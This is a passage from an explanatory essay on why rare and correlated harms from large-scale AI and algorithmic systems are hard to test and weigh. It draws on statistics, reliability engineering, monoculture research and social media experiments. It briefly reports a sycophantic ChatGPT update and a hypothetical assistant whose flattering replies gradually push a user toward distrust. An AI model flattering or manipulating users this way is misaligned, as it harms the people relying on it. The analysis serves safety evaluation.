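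How much voting helps depends on the task and on how different the models are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs by twelve language models for 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement possible if programs failed independently, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. On questions about Colombian law, voting was less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer and so outvoted any model that was right.

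### Correlation across users

Something similar happens when one model serves millions of people. If a thousand doctors each misread some X-rays, their mistakes mostly affect different patients at different times. If they all rely on one model and an update makes it worse at spotting a certain fracture, they all start missing that fracture on the same day.

The effect on an average is easy to derive. Take n decisions, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each decision, and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

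σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of n independent decisions, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the decisions carry only as much information about the average as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. A million decisions with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. Collecting more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 in this case.

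Suppose the model makes a million decisions a week and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The expected number of mistakes is 50,000 with or without correlation. The standard deviation of the weekly number is about 220 if the mistakes are independent, but about 21,800 if they have a correlation of 0.01. Staff who correct the mistakes could plan for 50,000 a week if the mistakes were independent, but with that correlation they would sometimes face 90,000. Correlation also weakens tests. A trial that runs for one week with one version of a model may cover a million decisions, but it samples whatever those decisions have in common only once.

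*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to language models that bet on the answers to questions. Ten copies of a model had error correlations of about 0.7, which made them equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to hardly more. One cause was the training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so a developer would have had good reason to keep it. The models were fairly small and answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions, on which models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

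#### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

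In an invented example, two firms hire from the same pool, which has one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time and otherwise far down the list. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 65 per cent of the time and second 5 per cent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate in 70 per cent of cases. If both use their own evaluators, the figure is 75 per cent, because the second firm can still hire the candidate if the first firm misses them. Yet neither firm wants to go back to its evaluator, because each has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate when both use the algorithm, and a firm that switched alone would have slightly less than 34 per cent.

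Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of either ranking must on average be better than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, some more accurate algorithm will leave both firms worse off. The theorem does not show that shared algorithms usually do harm. In the example, an algorithm that found the outstanding candidate 80 per cent of the time would be better for everyone.

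*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses what suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve, for any number of firms and sources of advice. This requires rankings that are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings are biased enough to break that condition, the loss has no fixed limit.

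#### How alike language models are

Comparing the errors of separate models can show whether they behave like one shared algorithm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors also make the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct.

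Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, around 20 per cent had none. Some of these people may have been a poor fit for the job. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose between them. Firms found the best applicants when they used the latest models, although these models made more similar errors than models picked at random.

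Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the agreement between models. Models can give the same wrong answer because a question is hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest exam question without copying from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. Garg had worked on the earlier measurements and Raghavan on the theorem.

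But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a weakness that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared. In the larger and more varied collection some of it remained, and it was related to who had made the models rather than which subjects they were good at. Buying models from different companies may help if they fail together because of similar training, but it will not help much if the questions are simply hard.

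### Accumulation

A series of outputs can do harm even if each one is acceptable. Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that a friend is deceiving him, and discusses it with an assistant every day. Each conversation raises the odds he gives to deception by 5 per cent. The first moves his estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent, and a reviewer who read it would find the reply sympathetic and reasonable. After 60 such conversations, if nothing else lowers the odds, he is 95 per cent sure that his friend is deceiving him.

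Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They see three reasons for it. First, a gradual loss of confidence cannot serve as evidence in the way a dangerous answer can. Second, blame is hard to assign, since someone who becomes isolated while using an assistant may be using it because of the isolation. Third, to measure a slow change, researchers have to decide which outcome to follow, for how long, and what to compare it with.

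Li and colleagues do not rank these harms above existential threats or claim that repeated use is harmful in general, since advice is supposed to change people and some studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness for a while. They use social media as a guide to what researchers should look for, but concede that it proves nothing about assistants. They suggest that flattery might encourage users to confide more, giving an assistant material for manipulation, but add that no study has established the whole chain. They also warn that a company could use the search for harmful patterns as an excuse to surveil its users.

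Li and colleagues are right in their central inference that a test of single answers cannot show that months of use are safe. Their claim that people underestimate these harms is weaker, because it requires a rough idea of how large the harms are, and they don't offer one. The example of the suspicious man depends on the same unknown. If the effect of each conversation faded by the next morning, he would still be close to 50 per cent after two months.

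### Whether accidents are inevitable

Safety researchers have argued for decades about what follows from mechanisms like these. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He looked at whether a system has complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Coupling is tight if one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, some combination of small failures will surprise the operators, and they will not have time to work out what is happening. Safety devices may not help, because they add parts and therefore interactions. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues summarise the conclusion that accidents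 are inevitable in such systems. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. He thought that society should give up technologies such as nuclear power, whose accidents could be catastrophic.

Cloudflare's outage, which spread within minutes and looked like an attack, fits this description well. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT fits less well. Its causes were complex, but OpenAI had days to act. It lacked a clear sign that something was wrong. Perrow's theory also gives no way to measure complexity and coupling in advance, so people may call a system complex only after it has failed.

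Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful than Perrow. From the 1980s they studied organisations that seemed to have every property he feared and yet had very few serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, crews train constantly, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. People report their own mistakes and expect to be thanked. These high-reliability theorists argued that if such organisations can run dangerous systems safely for decades, accidents depend on how people organise their work, and the technology does not make them inevitable.

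An AI company could learn from this. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off before the GPT-4o update, and on a carrier that feeling might have been enough to stop a launch. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, and others with the same habits may have had worse luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near misses behind the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons. A carrier crew also repeats much the same operation thousands of times and sees at once when it goes wrong, while developers of an AI assistant change their product all the time and may never hear about most of the harm it causes.

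The two schools disagree more in tone than in logic. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still happen only once in a century. In practice, the rate is what matters. If one change in 10,000 causes serious harm, a company that makes 100 changes a year can expect one such case a century, while a company that makes 20,000 can expect two a year.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who took part in the experiment with the 27 programs, rejects the idea that designers must either accept accidents or rely on vigilant staff. She argues that an accident happens because nobody enforced the limits that would have kept the system out of a hazardous state. Jatho and colleagues mention the rocket Ariane 501, which exploded on its first flight in 1996. It had a backup for its guidance computer, but both computers ran software from an older and slower rocket. The new rocket's sideways speed produced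 a number too large for the software to store, and both computers shut down, as their designers had intended them to do after an error. The mistake was reusing the software without checking it against the new flight path.

The best argument for Leveson's view is that engineers can often prevent an accident without foreseeing its cause. A rule that engineers must load every file on some real machines before releasing it would have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file, and most others that crash computers, even if nobody had guessed what was wrong with them. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, is a procedure for finding such rules. But somebody has to think of the loss first, and Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on which experts take part in the analysis. Like complexity, "inadequate control" is also a description that fits almost any accident afterwards.

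### The case for and against calculating risk

A company that follows Leveson's approach may find a hundred possible hazards but have the staff to deal with only ten. Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment argue that the company then needs numbers to choose which ones to deal with. Engineers developed this method largely for nuclear plants. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each could unfold as safety systems work or fail, and estimate the probability and damage of every outcome.

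Defenders of such calculations say that good ones account for dependent failures, although critics often object that they assume independence. Knight and Leveson noted in 1986 that engineers already looked for common failure modes in critical hardware. The formula with β is one of the standard ways to include them, and it also shows why even rough numbers are useful. A company with the two parts described earlier could add a third part or remove half of the shared causes. The third part would reduce the risk of total failure by less than 1 per cent, while removing half of the shared causes would reduce it by almost half. Removing shared causes would still be much better if the shared proportion were really 3 per cent or 30 per cent. People who refuse to estimate probabilities still have to decide what to fix first, and their guesses are harder for others to check.

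This argument is strong where engineers have long records of similar parts, as they do for pumps and valves, but it is weaker for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical tests cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A single machine with a failure rate of one in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Running several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because experiments cannot confirm at such low rates that the versions fail independently. A newly trained model has no record, and the next update may make whatever record it accumulates obsolete.

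A calculation also leaves out any hazard the analysts did not list. If nobody thought of the teenager whose feed fills up with sad posts, that harm counts as zero in the total. The numbers are therefore more useful for ranking known hazards than for declaring a system safe. Leveson's approach is better at finding hazards that involve no failure, so a company can sensibly use it to list the hazards and then use rough probabilities to decide which to address first.

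Theory alone cannot supply those probabilities, or even show that a mechanism does more harm than good in a particular product. At a correlation of 0.01, the million decisions are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, but at a correlation of 0.000001 they would be equivalent to about 500,000. Two engineers who accept the same formula can therefore disagree about whether a trial was large enough, and they can settle the question only with measurements from the product itself.

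## Statistics and judgement: why rare harms are hard to test for and to weigh

If an assistant shows no failures in testing before release, its developers can rule out only failure rates above a certain level. In a very large service, a rate below that level can still produce many failures. Even people who know the rate can find it hard to judge how much it matters.

### The rule of three

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer in a proportion p of conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations contain no dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so if p were higher than 3/n, the test would find no dangerous answers less than one time in 20. The rule of three therefore takes 3/n as the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering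 and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. If none of 100 patients has had a certain complication, its risk could still be 3 per cent.

After 10,000 clean conversations, the limit is 3 in 10,000. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that would be 300,000 dangerous answers a day. The test gives no reason to expect that many, and the true number could be zero, but the developers can't rule out either. They would need three million clean conversations to lower the limit to 1,000 a day. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

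The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of those the assistant will have with users, and that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the sample leaves out some kind of use, the limit doesn't apply to it. CrowdStrike's tests had such a gap, which the company discovered when a pattern first needed a value in the 21st field.

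Some statisticians object that the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when analysts add several limits together. For example, if they look for ten kinds of harm in the same 10,000 conversations and find none, the limit for each kind is 3 in 10,000, and the ten limits add up to 30 in 10,000. But since none of the ten kinds occurred, the limit for all of them together is still 3 in 10,000.

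*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that estimates should be candid rather than conservative, and should use everything known about a risk before the test. If earlier versions of the assistant gave dangerous answers in one conversation in 100,000, a reasonable estimate for the new version might be 10,000 a day rather than 300,000. This estimate is sensible if the new version is much like the old ones. But the developers are testing it because they changed something, and 10,000 conversations are too few to show whether the old rate still applies.

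### How large an A/B test has to be

In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a system. Suppose the old version harms 1 user in 10,000 during the test and the new one harms 2 in 10,000. With n users in each group, the new version would be expected to harm 0.0001n more people than the old one. Both counts also vary by chance. When events are rare, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, so the standard deviation of the difference is about √(0.0003n).

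Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally harmful, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. That chance is called the power of the test. To meet both conventions, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations:

0.0001n = 2.8 × √(0.0003n)

n = 2.8² × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The company therefore needs about 235,000 users in each group. It would expect the old version to harm about 24 users and the new version about 47. With only 50,000 users in each group, the expected counts would be 5 and 10, and the company would detect the difference roughly one time in four. If the company released the new version to 500 million people, that version would harm 50,000 more people than the old one would.

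Smaller increases are much harder to find. If the new version raised the harm by a tenth, from 10 to 11 users in 100,000, each group would need about 16.5 million users. The update would still harm an extra 5,000 people among 500 million.

A service of that size can easily find 470,000 users for a test, since they are less than 0.1 per cent of the total, but it is harder to find out which of them came to harm. If the company hears about only one case in ten, it needs 2.35 million users in each group. And if it checks 100 kinds of harm, about five will look significant by chance even when the update is harmless. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of users needed in each group from 235,000 to about 560,000.

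The usual statistical conventions also favour launching an update. They set the risk of blaming a harmless update at 5 per cent, but the risk of passing one that doubles the harm at 20 per cent. A company could reverse the burden of proof and launch only if the data rule out a doubling. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. If the two versions are equally safe, the company needs about 157,000 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling. If it tests too few people, it has to delay the launch.

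### Proving very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. As with online services, the requirement is strict because the systems are so widely used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

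Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of such a system would wait more than a million years, on average, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure allows only a rough estimate of the rate. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six programs whose failure rates fell as engineers removed bugs, and found that reaching the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

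These figures assume that each input has the same chance of causing a failure and that the tests resemble real use. Butler and Finelli also found that the million years shrink to 16 months in the exceptional case where a system receives only one input a day in use but engineers can test ten a second. An AI assistant is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a company can run thousands of copies at once on simulated conversations. But somebody still has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

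Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure. They treated failures as random events at a constant rate and assumed that the engineer knew nothing about that rate beforehand. The chance of a further t hours without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. Applied to the assistant, 10,000 clean conversations give an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. A service with a billion conversations a day gets through those in less than a second.

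An engineer who already trusts the system can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that trust. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system is as likely as not to run for a million hours, the engineer essentially has to believe it before the test. A good record with earlier products justifies only modest trust. If n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). CrowdStrike had released four patterns of the new type without trouble, so this formula gives the fifth a one in six chance of failing. That is too pessimistic for a company with years of other experience, but the four releases added little to that experience.

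Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether engineers can build up trust through a series of small changes. If each change improves a weak part of a proven design, and the product then stays in use long enough to show that it works, the final version may deserve great confidence. This holds only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. In software, a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault may be. Even a tiny edit can therefore make the program's good record a poor guide to its future reliability, unless the engineers can show that the edit doesn't affect the rest of the program.

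Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. They also denied having set a numerical limit for all software, since how much anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available.

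#### The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these arguments because a company has since collected much of the evidence that once seemed impractical to collect. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To show a 20 per cent improvement with 80 per cent power, the fleet would need 11 billion miles and about 500 years, and a 5 per cent improvement would require 215 billion miles.

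Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known, which made their figures too low. They concluded that test drives alone could not prove that self-driving cars were safe before release, and suggested pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reported that they had 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about three crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. The result is statistically significant even though 220 million miles is far less than the 11 billion needed to detect a 20 per cent difference in deaths, because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference was much larger than 20 per cent.

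Kalra and Paddock were still right about deaths. At the rate they used, human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo also collected its evidence after release, by carrying passengers on public roads. The figures are the company's own, though its methods have passed peer review, and the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The total covers all the driverless miles so far, so it is weaker evidence about the latest version of the software.

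### Many people at low risk

Many companies want to protect "vulnerable users" in particular. This can fail to prevent most of the harm because, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), a large number of people at a small risk may produce more cases than a small number at a high risk. In one of his examples, the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and more than 13 per 1,000 for mothers over 40. But because the younger women had most of the babies, they had about half of the babies with the syndrome, while the women over 40 had about an eighth.

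The same can happen with an assistant. Suppose that 10 million of its 500 million users are vulnerable and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm in a year, while the other 490 million have a 1 in 20,000 chance. The vulnerable users are 20 times as likely to be harmed, but account for only 10,000 of the 34,500 cases. A safeguard that completely protected four-fifths of the vulnerable users would prevent 8,000 cases, while a change to the model that reduced everyone's risk by a third would prevent 11,500.

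The company would also have to find the vulnerable users. If its classifier flagged 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else, three-quarters of the people it flagged would not be vulnerable. Someone who is well can also be in crisis three months later.

Rose did not claim that measures for everyone are always better. If the vulnerable users had a 1 in 100 chance of harm, they would account for 80 per cent of all cases, and the targeted safeguard would prevent far more cases than the general one. He also described a drawback of measures for everyone, which he called the prevention paradox. They can do a great deal of good in total but offer each person very little. Most people get no benefit, so even a small burden on each of them can outweigh the gain. If the change to the model also made its answers slightly worse for 490 million people, that loss would have to be weighed against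 the harm it prevented.

### How people judge large numbers

Somebody then has to decide whether 34,500 cases are too many. Psychologists have found that people often respond weakly to the size of such numbers, a tendency economists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known experiment, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

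The study has a serious weakness, because the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds, so anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to pay more. The oil company Exxon had funded the work, and it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable because it faced large claims after the Exxon Valdez spill. Most of the similar studies that the economist Richard Carson reviewed in 1997 had found that people would pay more for a larger benefit. Desvousges and two colleagues replied in 2012 that such an increase can be statistically significant and still be far too small. Complete indifference to numbers therefore seems unusual, but people may still be much less than ten times as concerned about a harm that is ten times as large.

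Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, studied a related effect they called psychophysical numbing. They asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, so each life saved from the larger disease counted for about a tenth as much.

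The respondents asked for 60 per cent of the people at risk in the first case and 34 per cent in the second, so both the share and the number seem to have mattered to them. Some may have had a sensible reason to consider the share. If a disease threatens 290,000 people and an institute promises to save only 9,000, another institute might do better with the money. But that reason doesn't apply to an experiment by Slovic and colleagues (2002), in which separate groups rated their support for airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 for equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for equipment that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives. People could see that 98 per cent was close to the maximum, but had nothing to compare 150 with.

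People can also pay too much attention to a count and too little to the total it comes from, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), students could win money by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although the first bowl gave them a lower chance of winning. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100.

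Professionals make this mistake too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent refused, but only 21 per cent refused when they read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so. However, after ruling out effects of question order, Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2011) found that the preference for larger counts disappeared in choices between gambles when enough money was at stake. So careful people with a good reason to get the answer right may be able to avoid the mistake.

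### "0.1 per cent of users" and "a million people"

In a service with a billion users, an update that harms 0.1 per cent of them harms a million people. The experiments suggest that a manager who reads the percentage is more likely to approve the update than one who reads the count. The participants were members of the public, students and clinicians, not people deciding on a software launch, so the size of the effect on launch decisions is unknown.

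The number of people harmed is a better guide than the percentage to how much a fix is worth. Suppose a repair costs 10 million dollars and would halve the rate of harm, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. In a service with a billion users, it would spare 500,000 people at 20 dollars each. In a service with 10,000 users, it would spare five people at two million dollars each. The percentages are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only those could not tell which repair was worth the money.

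A count of harms can make a good product look bad. Waymo points out that the number of collisions involving its cars rises as the fleet drives more miles, even if the rate falls. A count can also include people whom the product didn't harm. If a million users of an assistant become depressed in a month, perhaps 990,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, and the decision about an update should depend on the other 10,000. A count also doesn't measure severity, and a million minor annoyances may matter less than a hundred serious injuries.

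Both framings also fail as fixed limits. A rule that allows harm to 0.1 per cent of users permits five injuries in a service with 5,000 users and 500,000 in one with 500 million. A rule that allows five injuries in any service would require the larger one to keep the risk to each user to no more than one in 100 million, and showing this would take 300 million trials without an injury. The same rule would allow the smaller service to expose each user to 100,000 times that risk.

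## Controlled experiments: small effects across large user groups

A randomised experiment can separate the harm a change caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Social media companies have run such experiments on millions of people, and researchers have since found ways to run them without the companies' help. Trials of AI assistants are newer and much smaller.

### A voting message and a filtered feed

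On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a message about voting to nearly every adult American who logged in. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three groups. About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

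The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.72 points. The message without faces made no measurable difference. People were also more likely to vote if a close friend had received the message with faces. Bond and colleagues estimated that it brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends, which together made up 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. They pointed out that George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

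*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already urging everyone to vote. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among people assigned to see both a banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91 per cent among people assigned to see neither, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. Researchers often make such adjustments to reduce noise, but a result that needs one is less secure. The estimated effect per person was smaller than in the earlier experiment, but the estimated number of direct extra votes rose to 90,000 because Facebook had grown.

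Another Facebook experiment, by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), tested whether emotions spread through the feed. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left out some posts containing positive words from some people's feeds, and some posts containing negative words from other people's. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked its 689,003 participants for specific consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish the study but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

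In a Facebook experiment by Kramer and colleagues, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in a single person. The researchers wrote that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. But they counted words and did not measure moods. They argued that people could not simply be copying their friends, since those who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. However, a feed with fewer negative posts probably has a larger share of positive ones to copy.

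### Reordering the feed on X

Later experimenters did not need the platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues paid 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

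The day after the experiment, people whose extension had pushed hostile posts down felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both uncertainty ranges come close to zero, with the first running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The version published in *Science* in 2025 gives about 2 degrees in each direction, according to Northeastern University. Answers to questions inside the feed also showed changes of four to five points out of 100 in anger and sadness, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions.

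Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2-degree change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison is limited because the national trend has lasted for decades, and nobody knows whether the experimental effect lasted a week. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, saw at least some political posts and took part during the summer of an election year.

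The change had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts, so a company that judged it by those measures alone could have concluded that it did nothing. But the differences were mostly in the expected direction. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, against 0.52 per cent in the control group. With millions of participants, a company might find that such a difference was real and count it as an improvement.

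#### Switching an algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X used in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the feed setting to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. Readers will disagree about whether this change is a harm. The algorithm had no measurable effect on party allegiance or on hostility between parties.

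Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated effect was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists. Those users would still see the activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed, which is a likely reason the effect persisted. If this explanation is right, a company can withdraw a ranking change within a day and still leave part of its effect in place.

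However, the users had chosen their original feeds, and only 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. People who make that choice may react differently to an algorithm than other users do. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

#### The dispute over Meta's election experiments

The same asymmetry could explain an earlier result. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that this changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The participants had used the algorithm before the experiment, so its effects on whom they followed could have survived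 the switch. The result may therefore be weaker evidence that the algorithm did little political harm than many readers took it to be.

Bagchi and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation, which changed the ordinary feed while it was serving as the control condition. Bagchi's team calculated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed unusually little content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues defended their conclusions.

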